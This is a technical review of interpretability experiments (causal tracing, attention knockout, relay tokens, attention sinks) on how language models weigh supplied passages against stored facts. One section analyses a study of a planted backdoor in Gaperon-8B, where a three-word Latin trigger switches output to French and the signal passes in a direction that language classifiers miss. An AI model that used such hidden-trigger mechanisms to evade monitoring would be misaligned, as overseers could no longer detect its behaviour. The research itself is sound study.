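Causal tracing is slow on long prompts, so Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on a random sample of 50 examples. They added noise to the subject, and also to the entire passage when there was one, then restored MLP outputs from the clean run. In LLaMA-2, restoring the outputs at the subject's last token had an effect 5.3 times smaller with the passage than without it. They describe a similar result for Phi-2 but give no figure in the text. Following Meng and colleagues, they treat this effect as a sign of how much the model uses its parametric memory.

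They also restored attention outputs. The passage made little difference here, and the last token mattered most with or without it. They conclude that the model writes all the information needed for the answer into the last token's residual stream, from the subject when there is no passage and from the answer token when there is one. The result supports the claim about where the information is written, but it can't show which tokens supplied it, because restoring an attention output at the last token brings back contributions from all the source tokens together.

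They computed the contribution norms for all 1,209 queries, using the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. About 70% of the layers contributed almost nothing, so they kept only the top 5% of the contributions, and the means in the table are apparently averages over that 5%. The passage reduced the subject's mean contribution by 38% in LLaMA-2 and by 85% in Phi-2. The answer token contributed more than the subject in both models. We can compare these norms only within a model, because a norm depends on how long a model's vectors usually are. Phi-2's 72.60 therefore does not mean that it relied on the subject eight times as much as LLaMA-2 did.

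Attention knockout showed the clearest difference between prompts with and without the passage. Blocking the last token's attention to "Eavan Boland" removed most of the probability of "Dublin" when the prompt contained only the query, but less than 5% when it also contained the passage.

The contributions alone were not enough to predict these knockout results. With a passage, the subject still added 79% as much as the answer token in LLaMA-2, yet blocking the answer token caused a drop at least four times as large as blocking the subject did. The subject's contribution fell much less in LLaMA-2 than in Phi-2, but the drop from blocking it shrank more, from about 95% to under 5%. With a passage, LLaMA-2's answer therefore hardly depended on what the last token received directly from the subject.

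### Figures that conflict

In the caption to their chart of contributions, Wadhwa and colleagues describe the answer token's contribution as five times the subject's, but the means in the text give ratios of 1.3 for LLaMA-2 and 2.0 for Phi-2. They also describe the subject's contribution as half as large with a passage as without one, but the means show it shrinking by a factor of 1.6 in LLaMA-2 and 6.8 in Phi-2. The text is more reliable here because it gives the means to four decimal places. The fivefold figure may have come by mistake from causal tracing, where it is roughly right.

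The same nine researchers published a second paper in October 2024, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues). It summarises the same three experiments in two pages and adds further conflicts.

| Result | June 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in causal tracing | 50 | Over 1,200 |
| Fall in the causal tracing effect, LLaMA-2 | About 5 times | About 10 times |
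| Fall in the causal tracing effect, Phi-2 | No figure in the text | About 35 times |
| Fall in the subject's contribution, LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 | 1.6 and 6.8 times | 1.6 and 7 times |
| What the researchers blocked to get losses of 20% and 25% | The answer token, with a passage | The subject, without a passage |

The larger sample could explain the larger falls in causal tracing. The June paper reports a running time of four to five hours, apparently for the 50 prompts, so the full set would have taken about 100 to 120 hours. That is feasible, but Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a new run or explain why the ratio doubled.

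The last row matters more because it concerns the main evidence that the models read the answer from the passage. The June text reports losses of 20% and 25%, but only a caption identifies the blocked token, as the answer token. The October text gives the same two numbers for blocking the subject in a prompt without a passage. But in a separate June appendix on prompts without a passage, blocking the subject causes losses of 95% and nearly 60%. The two sets of numbers cannot both be right for the same experiment.

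The June version is more likely to be correct, because the caption and the appendix agree. If the October version is correct, the drop caused by blocking the subject shrinks from 20% or 25% (rather than 95% or 60%) to under 5% when the passage is added, and there is no knockout result for the answer token. In both versions, the passage makes the direct link to the query's subject less important.

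The earlier GPT-2 XL results don't settle which version is right, because neither paper on LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 states in its text how many layers the researchers blocked at a time.

### Two copies of the subject

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude more than their measurements show. From the small loss after blocking the subject, they infer that the last token "ignores" information from the subject in the query and "solely relies" on the passage, and that the models hardly use their parametric memory. Both conclusions assume that the last token would get remembered information from the query's subject. This assumption fails in two ways when the passage is present.

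First, the passage also contains the subject. When the experimenter blocks "Boland" in the query, the last token can still attend to "Boland" in the first segment and "Boland's" in the third. The first copy comes before "Dublin", so the causal mask keeps anything the passage says about her birthplace out of that copy's residual stream. Any facts about Boland that build up there must come from the model's own weights. Information from parametric memory can therefore still reach the answer despite the knockout.

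Second, the subject's copy in the query comes after the whole passage. Its residual stream could contain "Dublin" because the fact is stored in the model's parameters or because attention moved it from the first segment, an ambiguity that doesn't arise without a passage. So even if blocking the query's subject had made the answer less likely, we could not have attributed the drop to parametric memory.

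A better test would block every copy of the subject at once. If the answer's probability still barely fell, the last token would not be getting facts about Boland directly from her name anywhere in the prompt. The test would not rule out indirect routes through other tokens, a limit that *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) also notes for models that take images and text.

### Copying a repeated phrase

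The printed prompt also makes the task unusually easy. The passage contains the words "Eavan Boland was born in" followed by the answer, "Dublin", and the prompt ends with the same five words. Transformers can continue a repeated phrase the way it continued before, through a well-known mechanism called induction. In its simplest form, an attention head in an early layer records at each token which token came before it. A head in a later layer attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one. At the final "in", this later head attends to "Dublin", which follows "in" in the passage, and raises the probability of "Dublin" as the next token. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises earlier research that attributes the use of information in the prompt, as opposed to facts stored in the MLPs, to induction.

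Induction can work without the model recognising Eavan Boland or understanding that the query asks for a city. A match on "was born in" may be enough, because the phrase occurs only once in the passage. That would explain the small effect of the query's subject. The result would then show that the model can copy the end of a repeated phrase, but little about how it handles a passage that gives the answer in different words, such as "Dublin was Boland's birthplace". Many of the actual passages may be less repetitive than the printed one, since the script was supposed to exclude exact repeats of the query. But close paraphrases are likely, because GPT-4 wrote each passage around a sentence made of the query and its answer.

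Blocking attention to "Dublin" in the passage cut the answer's probability by only 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2. The loss ought to be much larger if the models simply copied that token. Some of the remaining probability may come from layers outside the blocked window, and some from later tokens that had already taken in information from "Dublin". The passage also contains other clues. Four of its five segments include "Ireland" or "Irish", and the fifth mentions Trinity College, which is in Dublin.

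The rest could come from parametric memory, which a model might fall back on when the answer token is blocked. To test this, Wadhwa and colleagues could have blocked the answer token and every copy of the subject together. If the joint loss were far greater than the sum of the separate losses, each source would be compensating when the other was blocked. Without that test, the 20% and 25% figures don't show that the last token uses memory, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it relies solely on the passage.

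These experiments also can't separate copying from recall for a more basic reason, which is that the passage and the model's memory both supply the same answer, "Dublin". *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) solves this by replacing the answer in the passage with the answer to a different query about the same relation. In our example, the passage might say that Boland was born in Oslo. The model must then have used the passage if it answers "Oslo", and something else if it answers "Dublin".

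### What the instruction asks for

Just before the query, the prompt includes an instruction to use the context information "and not prior knowledge". A model that follows this instruction will rely on the passage, so it would be odd to call this reliance a shortcut or a bias towards the passage.

The sentence may have had little influence, because base models follow instructions less reliably than models trained to do so. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report repeating the knockouts without it, which would have tested this. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which studies conflicts between memory and supplied information, instead instructs the model to answer based on "the context information and your knowledge". Results from the two prompts would not be directly comparable, even for the same model.

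"Shortcut" also suggests that the model skips work it should have done. But in most RAG systems, the designer adds a passage so that the model will use it instead of an outdated or mistaken memory. Whether relying on the passage is a fault depends on whether the passage is correct, and the passages in these experiments were always correct.

### Unequal comparisons

In the causal tracing experiment, the noise covers only the two words of Boland's name when there is no passage, but it also covers more than 90 other words when there is one. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject leaves those other words scrambled, and the last token can still attend to them. Even if the restored outputs contained everything the model has stored about Boland, the noise in the passage could prevent the last token from using it. A smaller effect with a passage therefore does not necessarily mean that the model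 used its memory less in the normal run.

Adding noise to only the query's subject in both conditions would not have worked either. The passage would still supply the answer, so the probability of "Dublin" might barely drop, leaving little to restore. Wadhwa and colleagues report only the indirect effects. The total effect of the noise in each condition would have shown what share of the drop in probability the restored outputs reversed.

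They also interpret the restored MLP outputs as parametric memory. This interpretation is less secure when there is a passage, because the clean outputs at the query's subject come from a run in which the subject had already attended to the passage. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reached a related conclusion from experiments with six architectures, finding that the same model component can carry information from the prompt and from memory at once.

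A different weakness of the contribution norms is that they cover only the top 5% of contributions. This makes the contrast easier to see, but the largest contributions may not behave like the rest. Suppose a subject makes 20 contributions without a passage, one of length 10 and 19 of length 1. With a passage, it makes one of length 5 and 19 of length 2. The top 5% is a single contribution in each case, and it halves, but the total rises from 29 to 43. The real totals probably did fall, since most layers contributed almost nothing, but the published means don't establish this. Wadhwa and colleagues also don't explain whether they took the top 5% for each query or from all the queries together. If they pooled the queries, the two means could describe different queries.

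Any passage would probably also cause some decline, whatever it said. A head's attention weights sum to one, so adding over 100 words leaves less for the subject unless the new words get no attention. If the added text took 38% of the attention in every head and nothing else changed, LLaMA-2's mean would fall from 9.01 to the observed 5.61. For Phi-2, the added text would have to take 85%. The subject would then add less to the last token, but not because the passage contained the answer.

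An irrelevant passage of the same length would have separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the extra text. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) includes this kind of control, giving the model documents retrieved for a different, randomly chosen query. Such a control could make a considerable difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that in over 60% of cases, six models given context disregarded an answer they had learned, whether or not the context was relevant.

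*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* also sorts its queries by whether each model can answer them without documents. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report testing this for their queries. GPT-2 XL answers them correctly, but LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 may not have stored the facts. If Phi-2 never learned where Boland was born, the passage can't be displacing a stored answer.

Even GPT-2 XL may have inferred "Dublin" from an Irish name instead of recalling Boland's birthplace. In its original continuation of the query, which the dataset includes, she was born in Dublin "in 1971" and the next sentence starts with "He". Boland was a woman born in 1944. Saynova and colleagues found this sort of guess among these queries.

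The subject's position could also affect the comparison between prompts. The subject usually comes first in the query without a passage but near the end of the longer prompt. Some of the 95% and 60% losses could reflect the first-token effect that Geva and colleagues found, unless the software added a start-of-text marker, which neither paper mentions. But the effect would have to be much larger than in GPT-2 XL to account for the whole difference.

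### Which claims hold up

The best-supported finding is that when these two models read a short passage that states the answer, the last token depends far less on direct attention to the subject in the query. This holds whichever version of the disputed numbers is correct, and it is hard to explain by position alone. The contribution norms also support it, although their size is uncertain. If the June caption is right, Wadhwa and colleagues also have reasonable evidence that the answer token affects the last token more than the query's subject does.

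The claim that the models make minimal use of parametric memory has much weaker support. It rests mainly on causal tracing, where the noise covers different amounts of text in the two conditions, and on a knockout that leaves another copy of the subject unblocked. The models may well have answered mostly by copying, given the repeated phrase. But the experiments would give similar results if the models had also recalled the fact at the subject's name, in either the passage or the query, without needing it for the answer. A weak link to the last token is evidence about last-token enrichment, but it doesn't show whether the subject was enriched.

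All the passages in this study were correct, contained the answer and came with an instruction to use them. The claim of a general bias towards supplied text needs evidence from prompts that leave open whether to use the passage.

### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments on newer models bear on the same claims, though they differ from this one in important ways. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) uses passages that contain false answers. For example, one passage places Elkhorn Ridge, a mountain ridge in Antarctica, in the Americas. The paper tests Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B, using only facts for which each model could produce either answer, depending on the context.

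When a passage stated the false answer with authority, the models almost never gave the true one. Farahani and colleagues then tried to reverse this by adding a vector to the residual stream:

v = (average x with an irrelevant passage) − (average x with a relevant passage)

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at a chosen token and layer, and α sets the strength of the change. The irrelevant passages mention the false answer in an unrelated sentence, while the relevant ones state it as a fact about the subject. Adding v therefore pushes the model toward treating the passage as irrelevant.

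Applying the vector with α = 30 to the false answer's token in an early layer restored the true answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the best results were 66% for Gemma2, 74% for T5Gemma and 25% for OLMo-2. The vector contains no information specific to Elkhorn Ridge, since it is an average over thousands of examples from 27 relations. The models must therefore have been able to retrieve these facts while the misleading passage was still in the prompt. This is direct evidence that a model can rely strongly on a passage without losing access to its memory.

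Restoring recall was also harder than inducing copying. A strength of −3 was enough to make the models copy an answer they would not otherwise have copied, and the change worked at the subject, the answer token or the last token. Recall returned only when Farahani and colleagues changed the answer token, and the text became less fluent. Changing the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the true answer. They interpret this as a sign that the model was already relying on the passage by then. After a successful change, Gemma2 attended less to the false answer and more to the subject, much as we would expect if it had returned to extracting the fact from the subject.

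The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped the mechanism they found. The models are also smaller than LLaMA-2, and the effect was much weaker in OLMo-2, the smallest of them, which makes it risky to extrapolate.

How often a model follows a passage can also depend on how certain it is of the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compared five models on facts of low and high certainty. Four followed the passage at least 94% of the time in both groups. Llama 4 Maverick, a much later member of the LLaMA family, followed it 94.7% of the time when certainty was low but only 72.0% when it was high. These figures measure answers rather than internal links, but they suggest that a result for LLaMA-2 may not hold for later LLaMA models.

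Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used attention knockout and activation patching to study Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. They put one irrelevant sentence before each query and gave no instruction. After a sentence about the Honda Civic, for instance, the model gave the original language of the film *A Secret* as Japanese rather than French. Across 106 million combinations of sentence and query, the extra sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers, though its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%.

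In about three quarters of cases, the model's first choice was still one of its top ten answers without the extra sentence. Cheng and colleagues traced the outcome to two competing sets of attention heads, one that works from the query and one that brings in the added text. Blocking important heads in the second set could change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French". So in Llama-3, the route from the query remains active when other text is present, and the answer depends on which route is stronger. A passage that states the correct answer would strengthen the second route without necessarily shutting down the first. Knocking out the query's subject alone could not reveal whether the first route was still active.

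## Information that reaches the answer through other tokens

Most of the knockouts so far block only the last token's attention to a source, so information can still reach the last token indirectly. A relay token is one that takes in information from the source and passes it on. We call the flow through relay tokens mediated, and the flow straight from the source to the last token direct. Wadhwa and colleagues measured only the direct flow when they blocked the last token's attention to the query's subject and found that the answer lost under 5% of its probability.

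### A three-token example

Take three tokens of the Space Needle query, "Needle", "city" and "of", and suppose that a 48-layer model does the following.

1. At layer 12, "city" attends to "Needle" and adds information about the tower to its own residual stream.
2. At layer 25, "of" attends to "city" and picks up that information, along with the meaning of the word "city".
3. At layer 30, "of" attends to "Needle" and takes more information from it directly.

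Blocking the link from "Needle" to "of" in every layer cancels only the third step. To measure the rest, an experimenter has to block the link from "Needle" to "city" or the link from "city" to "of". Suppose the score of "Seattle" gains 2 points from the direct flow, 3 from what "city" copied from "Needle", and 1 from the word "city" itself. The knockouts would then have these effects:

| Blocked link | What the last token loses | Fall in score |
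|---|---|---|
| "Needle" to "of" | Direct flow | 2 |
| "Needle" to "city" | Mediated flow | 3 |
| "city" to "of" | Mediated flow and the word "city" | 4 |
| "Needle" to both "city" and "of" | Everything from "Needle" | 5 |

Blocking attention from "of" to "city" confirms that the last token uses information held at "city", but it overstates how much information from "Needle" arrives that way, because it also hides the meaning of "city" itself. Blocking attention from "city" to "Needle" avoids this problem, as long as the block covers layer 12.

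Real effects rarely add up this neatly. If either route can supply the answer alone, blocking one may have no effect even though blocking both has a large one. The full query also has many more routes. Five tokens lie between "Needle" and "of", and a route can pass through any combination of them, so there are 2⁵ = 32 routes, only one of them direct. Experimenters therefore usually treat a whole group of tokens, such as the question, as a single relay.

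### What remains after blocking the question

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, on 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question. It blocked the last token's attention to the question in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. This drop is small given that the last token could not attend to the question directly, but guessing would score about 0.5, so the block removed roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

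The paper explains that the model can still answer because the tokens between the question and the last token, which are punctuation marks and the words that ask for a yes or no, can act as relay tokens. The knockout therefore measures how much direct attention to the question adds to the information from the relay tokens, not how much the answer depends on the question overall.

The paper also reports results for blocking the image and for blocking a random stretch of text of the same size. It repeats every test with the question before the image. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

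| Hidden from the last token | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| Image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The paper concludes that the last token gets its information from the question when the question comes last, and from the image when the image comes last. This is right for direct flow, but the model may still have used the hidden input even where the values are near zero. When the question comes last, its tokens have already attended to the image, so they may have supplied the visual information that the last token could no longer get directly. When the question comes first, the image tokens can carry information about the question.

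That second relay seems to work poorly. On the full NaturalBench test, which groups related questions and images, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of groups entirely right with the question last but only 27.0% with the question first. Repeating the question after the image raised the score to 35.0%. Adding up to 120 padding tokens in place of the repeated question made no difference, so the improvement came from having the question's words close to the answer, not from the extra positions.

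### Distracting images that act through the question

*Back to the Question* compared direct and mediated flow more fully. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about one relevant image, either alone or mixed with five irrelevant ones. The model answered 2,323 questions correctly with the relevant image alone but failed them when the distracting images were present. It got another 4,118 right in both conditions. (An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every position on the list of options.)

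The experimenters then blocked different links in layers 9 to 17 of 28. They counted how many of the failures each intervention fixed and how many of the correct answers it made wrong.

| Blocked links | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting images to the last token | 3% | 2% |
| Distracting images to all text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| Distracting images to everything | 56% | 5% |
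| All earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

The direct link from the distracting images to the last token hardly mattered. Most of the damage came through other text tokens, which took in irrelevant visual information before the last token attended to them. The last row shows an earlier method meant to stop images from interfering with each other. It still lets information from the distracting images reach the last token through the text, and it probably does so much harm because it also cuts the relevant image off from everything before it.

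The experimenters didn't block the second step, from the question to the last token. Blocking it would also have hidden the question. But that step more or less follows from the architecture, because information in the text tokens can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the last token. The last token's attention to the question peaked at layer 14, inside the blocked range. Blocking the images from the text in all 28 layers repaired 57% of failures, so the nine middle layers account for most of the effect.

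Attention weights at the last token would have been misleading. The five distracting images raised the last token's attention to images, averaged over the layers, from 3.6% to only 5.1%. The change was much larger at the question tokens. With one distracting image, 57% to 66% of their attention to images went to the relevant image, depending on the benchmark. With five, only 23% to 39% did.

### Direct and mediated routes for sound

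The balance between the two routes can depend on the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, studied four models that take recordings and text: Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni. They blocked three links separately, each in a sliding window of five layers:

- from the audio to the answer tokens (the direct route)
- from the audio to the prompt tokens (the first half of the mediated route)
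- from the prompt to the answer tokens (the second half)

The transcription test measured the rise in word errors on recorded speech. Blocking the direct route from audio to answer generally did the most damage, although blocking the link from prompt to answer also had a large effect in Step-Audio-R1. For multiple-choice questions about sounds, blocking either half of the route through the prompt generally hurt accuracy more than blocking the direct route. The link from audio to prompt tended to matter in earlier layers than the link from prompt to answer, as we would expect if the prompt tokens were relays. The size of the effects and the layers where they occurred varied a lot between models.

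This difference makes sense because a transcript has to reproduce every word of the recording, which would be hard to store in the vectors of a few prompt tokens, while a multiple-choice answer may depend on a single property of the sound. But stopping the answer from attending to the prompt also hides the question and its options, as with "city" in the three-token example. The damage from stopping the prompt from attending to the audio is therefore stronger evidence that audio information reaches the answer through the prompt.

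Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why the models did badly on questions about two clips joined together. Three of them scored 85% to 98% when naming the sound in a single clip, but only 35% to 67% on questions about the content, order or position of two joined clips. Qwen3-Omni still scored at least 83% on the two-clip questions. Joining clips raised the word error rate in transcription by at most 1.3 percentage points. Simple classifiers trained on the prompt tokens' vectors could still identify the two sounds, with peak accuracies between 67% and 90%, so much of the information still reached the prompt tokens, which is the first half of the mediated route.

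The failure could then lie in the second half, between the prompt and the answer. The knockouts can't confirm this, because Zhang and colleagues ran them on ordinary recordings that the models handled well. The questions about two clips were also harder than naming one sound, which could explain some of the drop.

### Answer options that attend to the passage

In a multiple-choice test on a passage, the options can be relay tokens. If the passage comes first, each option can attend to it, and the option's vectors may reflect how well it fits the passage. To test whether models depend on this, Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, blocked the options from attending to the passage in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four reading tests. The last token could still attend to the passage, the question and the options.

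| Test | Normal accuracy | Options blocked from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.08% | 30.47% |
| SciQ | 94.16% | 60.94% |
| RACE-M | 74.32% | 39.52% |
| RACE-H | 69.48% | 38.89% |
| Average | 69.26% | 42.46% |

Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to within 18 points of the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drop was similar in the three model families, at 28.1 points for Qwen, 25.3 for LLaMA and 26.9 for Gemma. The last token could still attend to the passage directly, but this was a poor substitute for options that had already attended to it. The question comes between the passage and the options, so it could also relay some of the passage to them, but this did not prevent the loss.

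When the passage comes after the options, the causal mask likewise prevents the options from attending to it. In that order, average accuracy was 54.54%, close to what the models scored without any passage. To restore the missing information, Ok and Lee copied in the options' vectors from a run where the passage came first, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Both results support the idea that the options relay information from the passage to the answer.

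However, accuracy was 12 points lower with the artificial block than with the passage last, even though the options cannot attend to the passage in either setup. The block may reduce accuracy in ways beyond keeping the passage's information from the options, or a passage close to the last token may be easier to use. Either way, the 26.8-point figure probably overestimates the mediated flow.

Asking the models to reason step by step should also help when the passage comes last, because the reasoning tokens can attend to both the options and the passage. Ok and Lee found that this narrowed the accuracy gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with it last. The scoring method also changed, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that reasoning restored the missing information.

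### When a hidden trigger has already taken effect

In the three-token example, a block on "Needle" had to start before "city" copied its content. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when such copying happens in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during training. If an English prompt ends with a certain sequence of three Latin words, the model continues in French. This trigger is nine tokens long, so its ninth token is the last token of the prompt.

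The average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens had a median of +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens also usually kept the model in English. French scored higher in only 12% of prompts with the shuffled trigger, compared with 98% with the real one.

Kulumba and colleagues blocked the trigger using the key-value cache. When a model generates text, it saves each token's key and value vectors at every layer, so that later tokens can attend to them without the model recomputing them. The researchers replaced the trigger tokens' saved vectors with zeros in chosen layers. Every later position uses the same saved vectors, so this hides the trigger tokens from potential relays as well as from the last token. They chose the layers in three ways.

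1. They masked one layer at a time. The two layers that mattered most were 0 (the first) and 17.
2. They masked layer 0 and then added more layers one by one. The model favoured English from the start and never switched back.
3. They masked the last layer and then added earlier ones. Masking only late layers had no effect, but the French signal gradually weakened as the mask extended back to layer 17.

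They conclude that by layer 17, attention has copied the trigger's information into the residual stream. A mask that starts later leaves the French output intact, even though the trigger caused it.

In a separate test, from layer 28 onward, corrupting the vectors at the first eight trigger positions had almost no effect, while corrupting the last position removed the French signal completely. An experimenter who looked only at those layers could wrongly conclude that the first eight tokens played no part.

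Causal tracing placed the copying in earlier layers. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the last token's residual stream one layer at a time, recovery rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5, and they infer that attention assembles the trigger at the last position in layers 3 to 7. No single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they replaced the trigger with noise but 47% when they replaced it with common English words, so the exact layers depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

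Hiding the trigger at layer 17 still has an effect, which suggests that the last position doesn't have everything it needs by layer 7. Kulumba and colleagues describe layer 17 as a second, smaller contribution and say its role is unclear. Restoring that layer's attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, but this varied widely between prompts. Layer 17 also can't replace the earlier copying, since later layers did not recover the signal from the other trigger tokens when they corrupted the last position at layer 15.

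The masking method could also create part of the discrepancy. A key vector of zeros gets an attention score of zero, not minus infinity, so a masked token still receives some attention but contributes nothing. Because the trigger includes the last token, the mask probably also keeps that token from attending to itself.

Information may also pass between tokens within the trigger. The order of the three words hardly matters (five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70%), but the order of the tokens within each word does. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention first combines the pieces of each word and then gathers the three words at the last position. This fits their finding that the last token's attention concentrated on the later trigger tokens, but they did not test it by blocking attention between tokens within a word.

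After the copying, the signal was hard to detect. Classifiers trained to tell French from English text labelled the last token's vector as English in layers 17 to 26. The MLP in the final layer then produced about 62% of the shift to French. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's normal representation of French. This explanation is less certain, because they could not find a consistent direction for French in most of those layers.

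The companion study *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, which agrees with layers 3 to 7 of 32. The study also compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the same language in ordinary text. The two sets shared between three and six heads, far more than chance would produce, so the model seems to process the trigger partly with the heads it normally uses for that language.

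### Blocking from a given layer or word onward

The trigger results show that a block's starting point matters. As with layer windows, a block from layer 20 onward leaves in place whatever the reading position received in lower layers. A block that starts at the 50th generated word leaves even more, because all the earlier words had full access to the source at every layer. Their text and saved vectors remain available, and any of them can pass on information from the source. A late block therefore tests whether the model still needs direct access to the source. To test whether it ever needed that access, the block must cover every layer from the first generated word onward.

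Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used late blocks to study when Qwen2.5-VL-32B stops needing an image. When the model gave only a final answer to a counting question, hiding the image from the answer tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy, as long as the question tokens had been able to attend to the image. Hiding the image from the question tokens did reduce accuracy, so those tokens seem to have relayed the image information the model needed.

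When the model reasoned step by step, the answer tokens did depend on the image. Blocking their attention to it from around the 32nd generated token onward lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it from the beginning, and blocking it from the 64th token onward lowered accuracy only slightly.

The effect of hiding the image depended on what the model had already written. In one task, the model first wrote which quarter of a picture contained a certain object, then counted the objects of a given colour in that quarter. Hiding the image before the model had written the relevant colours reduced accuracy, while hiding it afterwards caused no measurable overall loss. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image's saved keys and values with those of an altered picture that had a different correct count. The model's answers moved towards the new count only when they did so before it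 had written the colours. After that point, the model may have been using the written colours instead of the image, or it may have already computed its answer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

They then tested whether information from the image reached the answer only through the visible text. They took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model process them again, either letting the question tokens attend to the image or preventing them from doing so. From the next token on, they hid the image from the answer.

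| Could the question attend to the image when the model wrote the 64 tokens? | Could it when the model reprocessed them? | Accuracy before and after the late block | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% to 81% | 6 |
| Yes | No | 80% to 66% | 14 |
| No | Yes | 83% to 67% | 16 |
| No | No | 69% to 33% | 36 |

For the same 64 tokens, the loss was always larger when the question tokens had not been able to attend to the image. The words were identical, so their saved vectors must have carried different information. Osaka and colleagues don't identify which of these vectors caused the difference in loss.

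### Written reasoning as a relay

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and each sentence can influence later ones through the model's internal vectors or through the text itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a sentence's direct influence on a later sentence from its influence through the text in between. Their main analysis used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

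Researchers kept the text of a solution fixed and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. For each later token, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, then averaged these changes over each later sentence. Because no later token can attend to the blocked sentence, its information can't pass through their activations to the answer. But the later sentences remain in the text, including any conclusions the model drew from the blocked one.

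One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that the number has five digits, each worth four binary digits, and considers the answer 20. If a later sentence uses the 20, hiding the sentence about the five digits may hardly affect that later sentence, because the model can still read the 20. But the model might never have written 20 without the sentence about the five digits.

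Bogdan and colleagues measured that total influence by resampling. They had the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it. They kept only the continuations in the second set that began with a sentence different in meaning from the original. They then compared how often a given later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared in each set.

The results of masking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry indirect influence. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, a large masking effect between two sentences is weak evidence of how the solution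 would have continued without the first.

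## What a fall in probability proves, and what its absence does not

Suppose that blocking attention from "of" to "The Space Needle" halves the probability of "Seattle", while blocking attention to "located" doesn't change it. These results don't prove that the model needed information from the subject, or that it normally uses none from "located". The first knockout may have damaged a computation unrelated to the tower. In the second, the model may normally use "located" but reach the same answer another way when it can't.

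### Blocking an attention sink

Attention knockout moves the blocked token's weight onto the remaining tokens. If a head puts 0.98 of its weight on an attention sink, blocking the sink multiplies the head's other weights by fifty.

Many such heads are idle. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two that earlier researchers found. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. A head in LLaMA-2 7B spreads its attention over computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token in ordinary prose. Because the sink contributes so little, an idle head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the sink, the head has to attend to something else, so it adds content that the model would normally leave out.

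Ran-Milo proves that a softmax model needs a sink to stay idle in this way, at least in a simple task. The model reads a sequence containing one trigger token. At the trigger, it must output the average of all token vectors so far, excluding the start marker, and at every other position it must output zero. For a single attention layer, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so the layer can't simply attend to nothing.
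2. If it gives ordinary tokens noticeable weight where the output should be zero, it has to turn those tokens' vectors into almost nothing.
3. It would then lose the same vectors at the trigger, where it has to report their average.
4. At the other positions, it must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start marker, which has no content to report.

For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. If the attention weights don't have to sum to one, a layer can do the task perfectly with no weight on the marker.

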